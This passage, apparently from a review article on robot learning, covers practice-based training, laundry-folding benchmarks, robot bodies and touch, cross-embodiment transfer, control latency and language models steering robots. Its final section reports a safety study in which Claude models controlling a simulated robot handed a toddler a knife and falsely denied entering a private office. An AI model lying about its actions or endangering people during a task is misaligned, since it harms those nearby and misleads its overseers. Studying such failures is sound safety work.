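Practice roughly halved the failure rate at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. They also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

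Two of the experiments used no expert corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% overall. In the other experiment, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. If each attempt stopped at the 200-second limit, that was under 70 hours of practice. Removing one specific mistake this way takes far less work than collecting another large set of demonstrations.

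Assembling boxes took more work. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same practice data with two established reinforcement learning methods. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP, so the right data was not enough without a good learning method. However, the team didn't compare practice with an equal number of new human demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the robot's own attempts and how much from having more data for the task. There is some theoretical reason to credit the attempts, because the limits that Simchowitz and colleagues proved also apply to reinforcement learning that uses only expert recordings,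 and practice adds the situations those recordings leave out.

RECAP still relies heavily on people to judge the attempts, correct some of them and set up the task again each time. The robot also rarely explores deliberately, so it mostly refines approaches that already work some of the time. The gains were measured on one task at a time with a fixed pair of arms, and the run in a new home was a demonstration. A household would need those gains to carry over to rooms where the robot has never practised.

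### What Sunday's 99.1% counts

Sunday designed ACT-2 to stay reliable in new places. In July 2026 the company reported that its robot, Memo, had folded 778 of 785 garments in unfamiliar homes, a success rate of 99.1%. Sunday used the same model throughout and collected no training data in those homes. At least two people graded each fold.

极客公园 points out that Sunday and Figure, which reported 62% for towels, counted different things. Sunday counted each garment as one attempt, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If Sunday had required four successful folds in a row, its 99.1% per garment would have become about 96%, which is still much better than 62%.

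Different timing rules make the comparison harder. Figure allowed three minutes per towel, whereas Sunday counted folds that took longer, including any retries. A tenth of ACT-2's successful folds took more than about 3 minutes 14 seconds. If Figure applied its limit to each towel separately, the same rule would bring ACT-2 below 90% per garment, close to the 88.8% implied for Helix 2.5's towels. Helix 2.5 also seems faster, since 智东西 describes a video of it folding four towels in a little over five minutes. But shirts are harder to fold than towels, and a household may care less about speed than about whether the laundry gets done.

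Neither way of counting measures how serious a failure is. Even at a 99.1% success rate per garment, about one in six loads of 20 would contain at least one failed fold, but the owner would only have to refold a shirt. Putting away 13 of 14 toys earns no credit under Figure's rule, though most parents would happily accept that result. Breaking a lamp while picking up all 14 would be much worse.

Sunday's most useful evidence on Ensslen's objection comes from a separate experiment. It gave models with different amounts of pretraining the same final training, then tested each one in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. With no pretraining, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With 12% of the pretraining data, it succeeded 100% and 90% of the time, and with all of the data it succeeded in all 50 trials of each kind. So a policy can be reliable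 in familiar conditions without generalising, and pretraining on varied data can close most of that gap. This is strong evidence against the view that learning from human recordings cannot generalise, at least for laundry.

The small versions scored much lower in Sunday's other tests, between 44% and 76% with about an eighth of the data, so the tests evidently differed in difficulty. Sunday also says that pretraining and one-off demonstrations did not make the robot reliable enough for homes. Its engineers ran the robot repeatedly, looked for failures and trained the model to avoid them. Sunday has not yet published the details, so it is unclear how much of the 99.1% this process accounts for, or whether it resembles RECAP.

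The test was also narrow, covering nine types of garment and leaving out socks and underwear, which people usually pair or sort. Memo is learning to vacuum, tidy toys and make coffee, but Sunday has not yet tested those skills to the same standard. The company argues that a robot that does a few valuable jobs reliably may be more useful than one that attempts everything and succeeds 60% of the time.

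## Why does the robot's body matter if the model is large enough?

Some failures persist however well engineers train a policy, because the robot lacks the necessary sensor, reach or speed. If a hand can't detect that a plate is slipping, a larger network won't help. But some apparent limits of the body are really gaps in the data or the training. In April 2026, a pair of heavy industrial arms folded shirts under the control of a model that had no folding data from those arms.

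### What the body settles before training starts

Most robot arms end in a parallel gripper, a mid-1960s design with two stiff fingers that slide together and apart. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was still the dominant kind of robot hand because nobody had built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. A parallel gripper can pinch the corner of a shirt, but it can't roll a match between its fingers to turn it round.

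The shape of the arm matters too. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated robot arms in software, choosing parts and sizes at random from realistic ranges. It discarded any arm whose links collided with each other, then any that couldn't reach a sample of typical grasps. Of the arms that passed the collision check, 97.5% failed the grasp check. Only 0.016% of six-jointed arms passed both, compared with 0.653% of eight-jointed ones, about 40 times the share. Engineers design real arms far more carefully, but a robot still can't learn to open a door from demonstrations if its joints can't bring the gripper to the handle at a usable angle.

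The body also needs fast control. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network on the company's humanoid reads the cameras and sets targets for the joints 200 times a second. A much smaller network, with 10 million parameters, adjusts the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. A policy that sent three commands a second, as RT-1 did, could not keep the robot balanced, whatever data it had learned from.

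### What a picture of a match leaves out

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

A robot with cameras but no touch sensors has a similar problem. Suppose it is holding a match and has one chance to light it. If the grip is firm, it should strike. If the grip is loose, the match will swivel against the box, so the robot should tighten its grip first. A matchstick hardly changes shape when the gripper squeezes it slightly harder, so the camera may record the same image either way. For a policy that receives only the image $o$,

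$$P(\text{success}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a} P(a\text{ works}\mid o)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the robot's next action. If the grip is firm 70% of the time, and striking works only when it is firm while the other response works only when it isn't, the best policy is to always strike, which succeeds 70% of the time. Another million images of the same kind would make the estimate of that 70% more precise but wouldn't raise the success rate.

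The limit applies to one image at one moment, and a robot can sometimes work around it. A second camera might show a gap that the first one misses. If the robot can try again, it can watch whether the match swivels. Software can also roughly estimate force from how far a joint lags behind its commanded position.

Robots have lit matches without touch sensors. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used π0.5, which receives only camera images and joint positions. The robot had 40 seconds to pick up a match and a matchbox, strike the match, light a candle and drop the match in a bowl. The paper reports high success rates with its best control method. The woman with numb fingertips also lit her match in the end, but the video shows how much time a person can lose without fingertip sensation.

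### Adding touch sensors to a hand

Helix 02 runs on a robot with a camera in each palm and a touch sensor in each fingertip. The palm cameras can show an object when the robot's hand blocks the view from its head. The fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a small coin. Cameras can't measure these forces directly.

Figure presents four tasks that use these sensors: unscrewing a bottle cap, taking one pill out of an organiser, picking metal parts out of a cluttered box, and pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe. The syringe is the clearest case for touch, because the plunger's resistance varies and a picture of a stationary plunger doesn't show how hard the robot must push to move it.

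The company has published videos of these tasks, but no success rates and no comparison with the touch sensors switched off, so outsiders can't tell how much the sensors contribute. The match experiment is a reason not to assume the tasks required them.

Adding a sensor also creates a shortage of data, because neither older recordings nor videos of people doing housework contain readings from it. A company that adds touch sensors to its robots may have an enormous collection of images but almost no data to teach the network what the touch signals mean.

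### Is Brooks right about dexterity?

Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people's hands, however many videos companies collect. He says speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right signal and prepare it for learning. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. The human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and a video records none of their signals.

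He directed this argument mainly at Figure and Tesla, which had announced plans to train humanoids on videos of people. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

Models trained mainly on human activity have done well since then. GEN-1 packed phones with about an hour of robot data, and Helix 2.5 made beds in unfamiliar homes. These results count against the view that recordings of people can't teach a robot useful hand skills, but they are weaker evidence about fine dexterity. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already noted that a robot doesn't need a sense of touch to handle towels and T-shirts, because a simple pinch is enough, the robot can see its grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. The same is probably true of duvets and most toys.

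Peeling a cucumber is a harder test, because the blade has to press on the skin. In the π0.7 experiments, Ai and colleagues had robots peel vegetables, slice a courgette, turn a shirt inside out and make a peanut butter sandwich. The robots had parallel grippers, and the policy received no touch data. π0.7 closely matched models the company had trained specifically for each task. This is good evidence that many contact-heavy chores are possible without touch sensors, though π0.7 was trained on robot recordings of these tasks, not human video alone.

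However, these recordings also favour tasks that can be done without touch. People who steer robots remotely usually get little or no touch feedback, so they can demonstrate only what they can do by sight. A person in a video, by contrast, may be relying on touch at every moment, and the policy has to copy the movement without the signal that guided it.

Brooks is right that the touch information is missing, but he seems to have underestimated how much a robot can do without it. Figure has since added the kind of sensor he called for, at least in crude form. It is too early to check his forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

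### Using one robot's data on another

Roboticists can make data from different bodies compatible by describing movements in a shared format. One option is to record where the gripper goes and leave the joints out. If a robot's joint angles are $q$, its geometry determines the gripper's position and orientation, $x=f(q)$. To copy a gripper movement, software on the second robot looks for angles that satisfy

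$$f_{\text{new}}(q_{\text{new}}) = x$$

The function $f_{\text{new}}$ describes the second robot. A longer arm can reach the same point with different joint angles, so a recording of one arm picking up a cup can be used on another. But sometimes the equation has no solution because the second robot can't reach the point. Even when there is a solution, the second robot may have a better way to do the job. A short arm may have to grasp a distant cup from the side, whereas a long one can come down from above.

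The other common option is to predict joint movements directly, so the network has to learn what each body needs. π0.7 trained on both formats, with a label in its input indicating which one to use. For transfer between robots, Ai and colleagues used joint movements because gripper positions had brought no noticeable gain with their earlier models.

Engineers can also give the network a description of the robot. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this for walking in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*. They generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying limb length, the number of knees and how far the joints could bend. They trained a separate expert policy for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to imitate the experts. That network received the properties of every joint along with the usual sensor readings.

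Going from 5% of the training robots to all of them could double the network's score on robots it had never controlled. For robots with four or six legs, the gains levelled off at about 100 bodies. Humanoids are harder to keep upright, and their scores were still rising when the team had used all its training bodies.

The most informative comparison used only 5% of the bodies and added more recordings of each. Once the data reached four times the original amount, further recordings brought negligible gains in performance. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with rooms.

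The final network, trained on 817 simulated bodies, also controlled two real robots without further training. It walked well on a four-legged robot and less well on a humanoid. When the researchers restricted one of the four-legged robot's knees, it adopted a stable limp. They tested only walking on flat ground in simulation, with no cameras and no objects to handle. The training set also included robots similar in structure to the real ones.

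### More bodies or a better description?

OmniAct applies the same idea to robot arms that pick up and move objects and open and close doors and drawers. Its training data contains about a million simulated recordings from roughly 800,000 different arms. Each arm comes with a kinematic graph, which lists each joint's type, position and direction of movement and shows which joints are connected. Fan and colleagues give the positions relative to each camera, which helps the network relate a joint to the objects around it.

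OmniAct was tested on simulated arms and scenes that were absent from its training data. Robot bodies or the graph were then removed to measure the separate effect of each.

| Version | Success on unseen arms |
|---|---|
| Full OmniAct | 63.0% |
| Half the training arms | 56.5% |
| One eighth of the training arms | 36.2% |
| All the training arms, no kinematic graph | 57.9% |

The number of bodies seems to matter much more than the graph, but removing arms also removed their recordings. Because there was little more than one recording per arm, the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied arms from the effect of more recordings. The walking study is better evidence on that point.

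The graph mattered more on a real arm unlike most of those in training. Fan and colleagues tested OmniAct on a small arm called OpenYAM, whose reach was shorter than that of almost 99% of the training arms. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. A rival policy with the same training data but no graph completed none, and even a model that its developers had trained on OpenYAM's type of arm completed only 7. On a more typical arm, OmniAct completed 14 of 20 attempts and the rival without a graph completed 11.

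A gap of 13 to 0 is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one arm and one kind of task. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on many bodies covers arms similar to those in the training set, and that the graph helps the policy control arms at the edge of that range. If so, a description of the robot can replace some of the training data. OmniAct has only 400 million parameters and has not been tested on two-armed robots or humanoids.

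### When human hands become another robot

Robots have more difficulty learning from data of a human hand than from data of another robot arm, because the hand looks different, has more joints and leaves no record of motor commands. Researchers have tried to reduce these differences by masking out the hands in videos or drawing robot hands over them. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports a simpler approach. The team treated a person as another type of robot, used hand positions as the actions, and added the videos to π0.5's final training alongside related robot data.

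The tests used arrangements that appeared only in the human videos. For example, the robot data covered putting eggs in cartons, but only the videos showed sorting eggs by colour between cartons. Adding the videos roughly doubled the average score across four such tasks.

The team then repeated the final training on models with different amounts of pretraining. The less varied a model's pretraining, the less it gained from the human videos. In the egg test, models trained without human videos stopped benefiting from more pretraining after about 60% of the data, while models trained with them kept improving. With little pretraining, the network's internal representations of human and robot images were very different, but with more pretraining they overlapped.

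This experiment is one of the better arguments for scale, because a larger and more varied robot dataset made data from people usable. But the robot data already covered how to pick up the eggs, so the robot only had to learn where to put them. The experiment shows that robots can learn a new arrangement from people, which is easier than learning a new grip.

### Shirts on an unfamiliar pair of arms

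π0.7 provides the most impressive case of a manual skill moving between bodies. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light pairs of arms. They then asked the model to fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. Ai and colleagues write that this robot is hard to steer by hand because of its inertia and imprecise grippers. They had no recordings of it folding any laundry.

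The model succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried the same task on the UR5e arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average.

π0.7 didn't simply copy the old movements. On the small arms, people usually tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the larger ones, the model gripped from directly above, which suited their position better. In a separate task, people using the small robot held a bag open with one arm while the other put a shirt inside. With a single UR5e arm, the model placed the shirt in the bag without holding it open.

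A separate world model helped the policy by generating images of how the cloth and grippers should look a few seconds later. The policy used these images as a guide, so the result depended on more than the size of the robot dataset.

π0.7's training data included UR5e arms doing other tasks and other robots folding, so only the combination was new. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for tasks or combinations like this, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. The operators would presumably also have improved with practice. Still, the company did not have to record new folding demonstrations on a robot that people find awkward to steer.

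### The cost of a slower model

Larger models usually take longer to run, and the world doesn't wait for them. If a model needs time $\delta$ to produce a chunk of movements, and the robot carries out one movement every $\Delta t$, the delay in movements is

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

π0.5 sends a command every 20 milliseconds. On the system that Black, Galliker and Levine used, a new chunk of commands took about 90 milliseconds to arrive, including the trip over a local network. They cite a 7-billion-parameter model that still took 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip after its developers had optimised it for speed. At the same command rate, that is a delay of 16 commands, rounded down.

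Usually, the robot takes a picture, waits for a chunk of movements, carries out half a second of them, and stops to take another picture. If a plate slips just after the first picture, π0.5 first responds nearly 0.7 seconds later, but a plate that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds.

Black, Galliker and Levine's remedy, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The two chunks may not fit together. If the old one was taking the gripper over a bowl and the new one goes around it, the arm will jerk when it switches. Their algorithm therefore fixes the first $d$ movements of the new chunk to match those the robot will carry out anyway. It fills in the rest using the latest picture, staying close to the old plan at first and gradually allowing more change. The method works with existing flow-matching models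 without retraining.

The study tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including the candle task, over 28 hours of robot time. With this method, adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce how much the robot accomplished per second, while a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower as delay increased. Two methods that averaged old and new chunks shook the arms so violently that they triggered the safety stop. Real-time chunking also greatly improved results on the candle task, where the robot couldn't retry a failed strike.

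A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, because it can't respond to a new picture until the model has processed it. *FASTER* (2026) points out that work on real-time control has often overlooked this delay. General-purpose language models are even slower than specialised robot models, which usually have to interpret the image and then refine the movements over several steps before the first one is ready. *RAVEL* (2026) tries to shorten this delay.

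A powerful onboard computer also adds weight to a mobile robot and drains its battery, while a remote one adds network delay and becomes unavailable if the connection fails. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will grow as developers enlarge their models and run them remotely or on limited onboard hardware. Physical Intelligence began offering its models to customers over the internet in October 2026, so customers don't need the hardware to run them but still face network delay.

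Helix 02 divides the work between a slow network that interprets the scene and faster ones that move the body. This lets developers enlarge the slow network without making the robot lose its balance. But the fast networks have to stay small, so most of the extra parameters go into the slow one, which can't respond in time when a plate slips.

### Telling a data limit from a hardware limit

Engineers can often tell whether a robot's body or its training is holding it back by asking a skilled person to steer the robot using only its own cameras and sensors. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough, and better data or training should eventually let the model do it too. The UR5e arms passed this test for shirts, since operators folded most of them on the first attempt.

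A failed test is harder to interpret because the controls may be at fault. They may be too clumsy for the operator to use every finger, or may not relay what the robot's touch sensors detect. A policy connected directly to the sensors and motors could then do better than the operator, so engineers would need to improve the controls before concluding that the hand is the problem.

| Problem | What could remove it |
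|---|---|
| A familiar task on a somewhat different arm | Data from more kinds of robot, or a description of the arm |
| An object hidden behind the robot's hand | A camera in the palm, or a different approach if another angle gives a clear view |
| A grip force that no available image or joint reading reveals | A touch or force sensor, then data recorded with it |
| A handle the gripper can't reach at a usable angle | A different arm, gripper or base |
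| A response too slow to catch a slipping plate | A faster computer, a smaller model or a fast controller near the motors |

Physical Intelligence said some cabinets in its π0.5 tests were physically hard for the robot to open. Recording in a thousand more kitchens would add many cabinets to the training data, but only failed attempts for any that the gripper can't open.

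## Can a large general-purpose language model control a robot without robot training?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general-purpose model for work such as coding, 3D modelling and operating a computer. Within weeks, people were using it to move blocks and slice cucumbers with robot arms. Williams describes a test in which Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a cheap arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good.

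If a model trained on text, images and code can do the work of a VLA, then large amounts of that data can replace large amounts of robot data. The results so far suggest that this is possible for slow tasks with solid objects. Language models are much worse at tasks that need precise contact, and they are too slow and expensive for housework.

### How a language model moves an arm

Suppose the instruction is to put a red block in a bowl. When a language model controls the arm directly, the loop has four steps:

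1. Software sends the model the instruction, the latest camera images and the gripper's position.
2. The model outputs a target for the gripper, such as a point just above the block.
3. Ordinary software works out which joint angles will bring the gripper there, and motor controllers carry out the movement.
4. The cameras take new images, and the model checks whether the gripper has hold of the block before it outputs the next target.

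A VLA runs a similar loop but produces a chunk of movements in a fraction of a second, while GPT-6 Astra can take seconds to produce a single movement.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists three other ways for a language model to control a robot. The model can write a program that turns sensor readings into movements, give instructions to an existing robot policy, or train a new policy by reinforcement learning. A finished program can run without the slow language model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that researchers in the ACE-CaP-0 study used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. They then ran each task 30 times without the model, and 92.1% of the trials succeeded.

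Programs can be brittle, however. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several methods on one two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that detected the objects, built a 3D model of the scene and planned a path. The program succeeded in 30% of the 20 scenes and failed almost every time on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps. When GPT-6 Astra instead steered the gripper directly, using the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of scenes, at about $5 per scene. Programs are at a serious disadvantage in the open world if, as Toropov argues, their author has to anticipate every awkward case, even when the author is a language model.

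The form of the model's commands matters too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested five forms on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for generalist robot policies. The number of tokens is a rough measure of cost.

| What GPT-6 Astra outputs | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One gripper position at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| One direction and distance at a time | 18.1% | 1.9 |
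| One set of joint angles at a time | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Four gripper positions at a time | 11.4% | 0.4 |
| One to four gripper positions, as the model chooses | 20.0% | 1.1 |

Joint angles gave the worst results. This makes sense for a model trained on general data, since text and pictures contain a lot of information about where things are but very little about how far a robot's elbow should bend.

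### GPT-6 Astra and trained robot policies

GPT-6 Astra's early results varied widely by task. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Although twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, and the true success rate for the block could be as low as 75%, chance can't explain a gap between 19 and 2. Both tasks start with picking up a small object and moving it to a visible place, but the puzzle piece has to line up with its slot, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (2026) reports that these tests, which Robocurve published, cost $0.94 per run with Astra and $2.12 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which also failed at fine precision.

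Soon after its release, GPT-6 Astra briefly topped the RoboDojo leaderboard, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. The joint research team later tested the two models in simulation, separately and together, using a version of π0.5 with extra training on RoboDojo's own demonstrations.

| Setup | Success rate | GPT-6 Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 moves the arms unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
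| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra checks π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra checks π0.5's movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

In the third row, GPT-6 Astra had no RoboDojo demonstrations, yet it succeeded more than twice as often as a VLA trained on them. This is good evidence that general training can replace some robot data, although both models failed most of the time.

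The fourth row, however, is evidence that π0.5 learned something useful about movement from its robot data that GPT-6 Astra lacked. π0.5 performs poorly by itself on these tasks, but GPT-6 Astra did much better when it could accept, change or reject π0.5's proposed movements. The number of tokens barely changed, so extra computation by the language model probably doesn't explain the improvement. The combination worked only when GPT-6 Astra checked the proposed movements. π0.5 did no better when it simply followed GPT-6 Astra's subgoals.

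### Demonstrations without training

The results in the last two rows of the table come from in-context learning, the same ability that lets GEN-1.5 copy a task from a short recording without retraining. The joint research team gave GPT-6 Astra the benchmark's training demonstrations before the test and let it prepare its own reference material for each task. This typically included written instructions, recorded movements, pictures of good grasps, short programs and ways to check whether a step had worked. The team then froze the material and started each trial in a new session.

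GPT-6 Astra adapted the recorded movements to the scene. When loading a ball into a box with two hands, for example, it corrected for a work surface 4 to 5 centimetres higher or lower than in the demonstrations. On four simulated humanoid tasks, demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

The material was less useful for tasks that differed from the demonstrated ones. One group of RoboDojo tasks uses familiar skills for new goals and has no demonstrations of its own. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rate on this group, where it used material from the other groups. So a language model can learn from robot data without retraining, but it has trouble with tasks that nobody has demonstrated. These experiments don't show that it can do without robot data, because the demonstrations are robot data.

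The team also gave GPT-6 Astra ten times as many steps as RoboDojo normally allows. When the model had demonstrations, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could notice mistakes and try again. It could not recover from some mistakes. In one trial, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid. GPT-6 Astra stood the cup up and kept pouring, but the trial had already failed.

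Those extra steps cause little trouble in a simulator, because it pauses while the model works. RoboDojo's normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. With the longer limit, a trial took more than three hours. Anthropic also pauses its simulator in tests of direct control, because the models would otherwise react too slowly to pass many of them. These tests measure whether a model can find the right movements, but not whether it can find them in time.

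### What changed on real robots

The joint research team ran GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, including single arms, robots on wheels and a humanoid. The model received no demonstrations. People wrote down facts about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes suggested where to grasp an object. Trials normally had a limit of 60 minutes.

| Task | Successful trials |
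|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things around a room, on one of the wheeled robots | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The results for blocks and plugs closely match the September tests with the bowl and the puzzle piece. Repeated attempts also did more harm than in simulation. Two plug trials ended when the arm collided with something and shut down. The fingers of a robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated grasps, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. The model receives no direct signal of how much its commands strain the motors.

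Success could depend on human help. With one pair of robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy. After people wrote basic grasping movements for it, it succeeded in three out of three. Writing those movements is far less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations, but someone with expertise still had to do it for those hands.

Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra moved a robot's camera to get a better view, which a policy trained on demonstrations might do less well. It was controlling a two-armed robot and had to put a flower in a vase, but the gripper's camera showed only the stem. It moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. People who steer robots usually watch the scene directly, so they rarely move a robot's camera for a better view, and their recordings contain few examples of this for a policy to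 copy.

Speed is a much bigger obstacle. On the humanoid, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run deciding what to do next, and one manipulation trial took over an hour. The team also built a simulated flat where time keeps passing while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it took about 90 seconds to do so, and the egg burned. In another run, it left the fridge open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table.

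Newer models are better, but still expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index of robot control. In late November, general-purpose language models held the top two places: GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at a cost of about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task. These figures include the failures. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

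$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

With a cost per completed task of $C = \$115$ and a success rate of $p = 0.1$, an attempt costs about $11.50 and, by the same calculation, takes about three minutes. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best system will complete nine in ten of these tasks for about $12 each. That would still be about $240 an hour, unless tokens also become cheaper. The forecast is uncertain because it extends a trend of less than three months, and most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart.

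### Pianos, dishes and laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents AA-Robotics-Sim, the company's second robotics benchmark. The first, AA-Robotics, gave language models control of a physical arm in October. AA-Robotics-Sim followed in November and uses a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice runs and can keep the notes and code it writes. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model.

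GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Like every other model, it also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

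The worst results were on two household tasks. In 90 episodes, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Both chores are simple to understand for a model that can work out a checkmate, so the difficulty must lie in seeing, reaching, gripping or letting go. A plate has to fit between the prongs of a rack, and laundry changes shape as the robot lifts it.

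The conveyor result doesn't quite fit this pattern, because seating a part also takes precise contact. Models may succeed here because a rigid part needs much the same movement each time, so they can reuse the code they saved from practice. Simulated contact can also require less precision than real contact. Language models are clearly weak at tasks involving contact, but they can overcome this weakness in some repetitive tasks.

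### What general training supplies

Another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, tests understanding and handling separately. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

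One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could already make the right movement but did not select it for this object until instructed. A spoken or written instruction is unlikely to correct an error of precision, such as a plug that is two millimetres off.

The same tests suggest that language models make up for weak physical skill by checking their work. When the testers stopped telling GPT-6 Astra how far each movement had missed its target, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier steps, it solved two of four block puzzles instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

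A robot could therefore use a large general model to plan and a trained policy to move its arms, as Gemini Robotics 1.5 does. The RoboDojo experiment with π0.5 supports this division of labour, but researchers disagree about whether it will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually do both jobs. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that GPT-6 Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot.

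For now, tests using paid work support Shen's caution. Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November, is based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Language models also have safety training that most robot policies lack, and developers might hope that a model that declines to cause harm in conversation will do the same when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested this with five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always responded safely and honestly to text descriptions of the situations, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

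Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had gone in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things.

Researchers report that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A model can't refuse to hand a knife to a toddler if it hasn't recognised the knife or the toddler. Better vision should help with that, but poor vision wouldn't explain a false denial by a model that had already identified the truth as likely. Refusals in text are therefore weak evidence that a robot will be safe, and developers have to test the model while it controls one.

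### Have these models had robot training after all?

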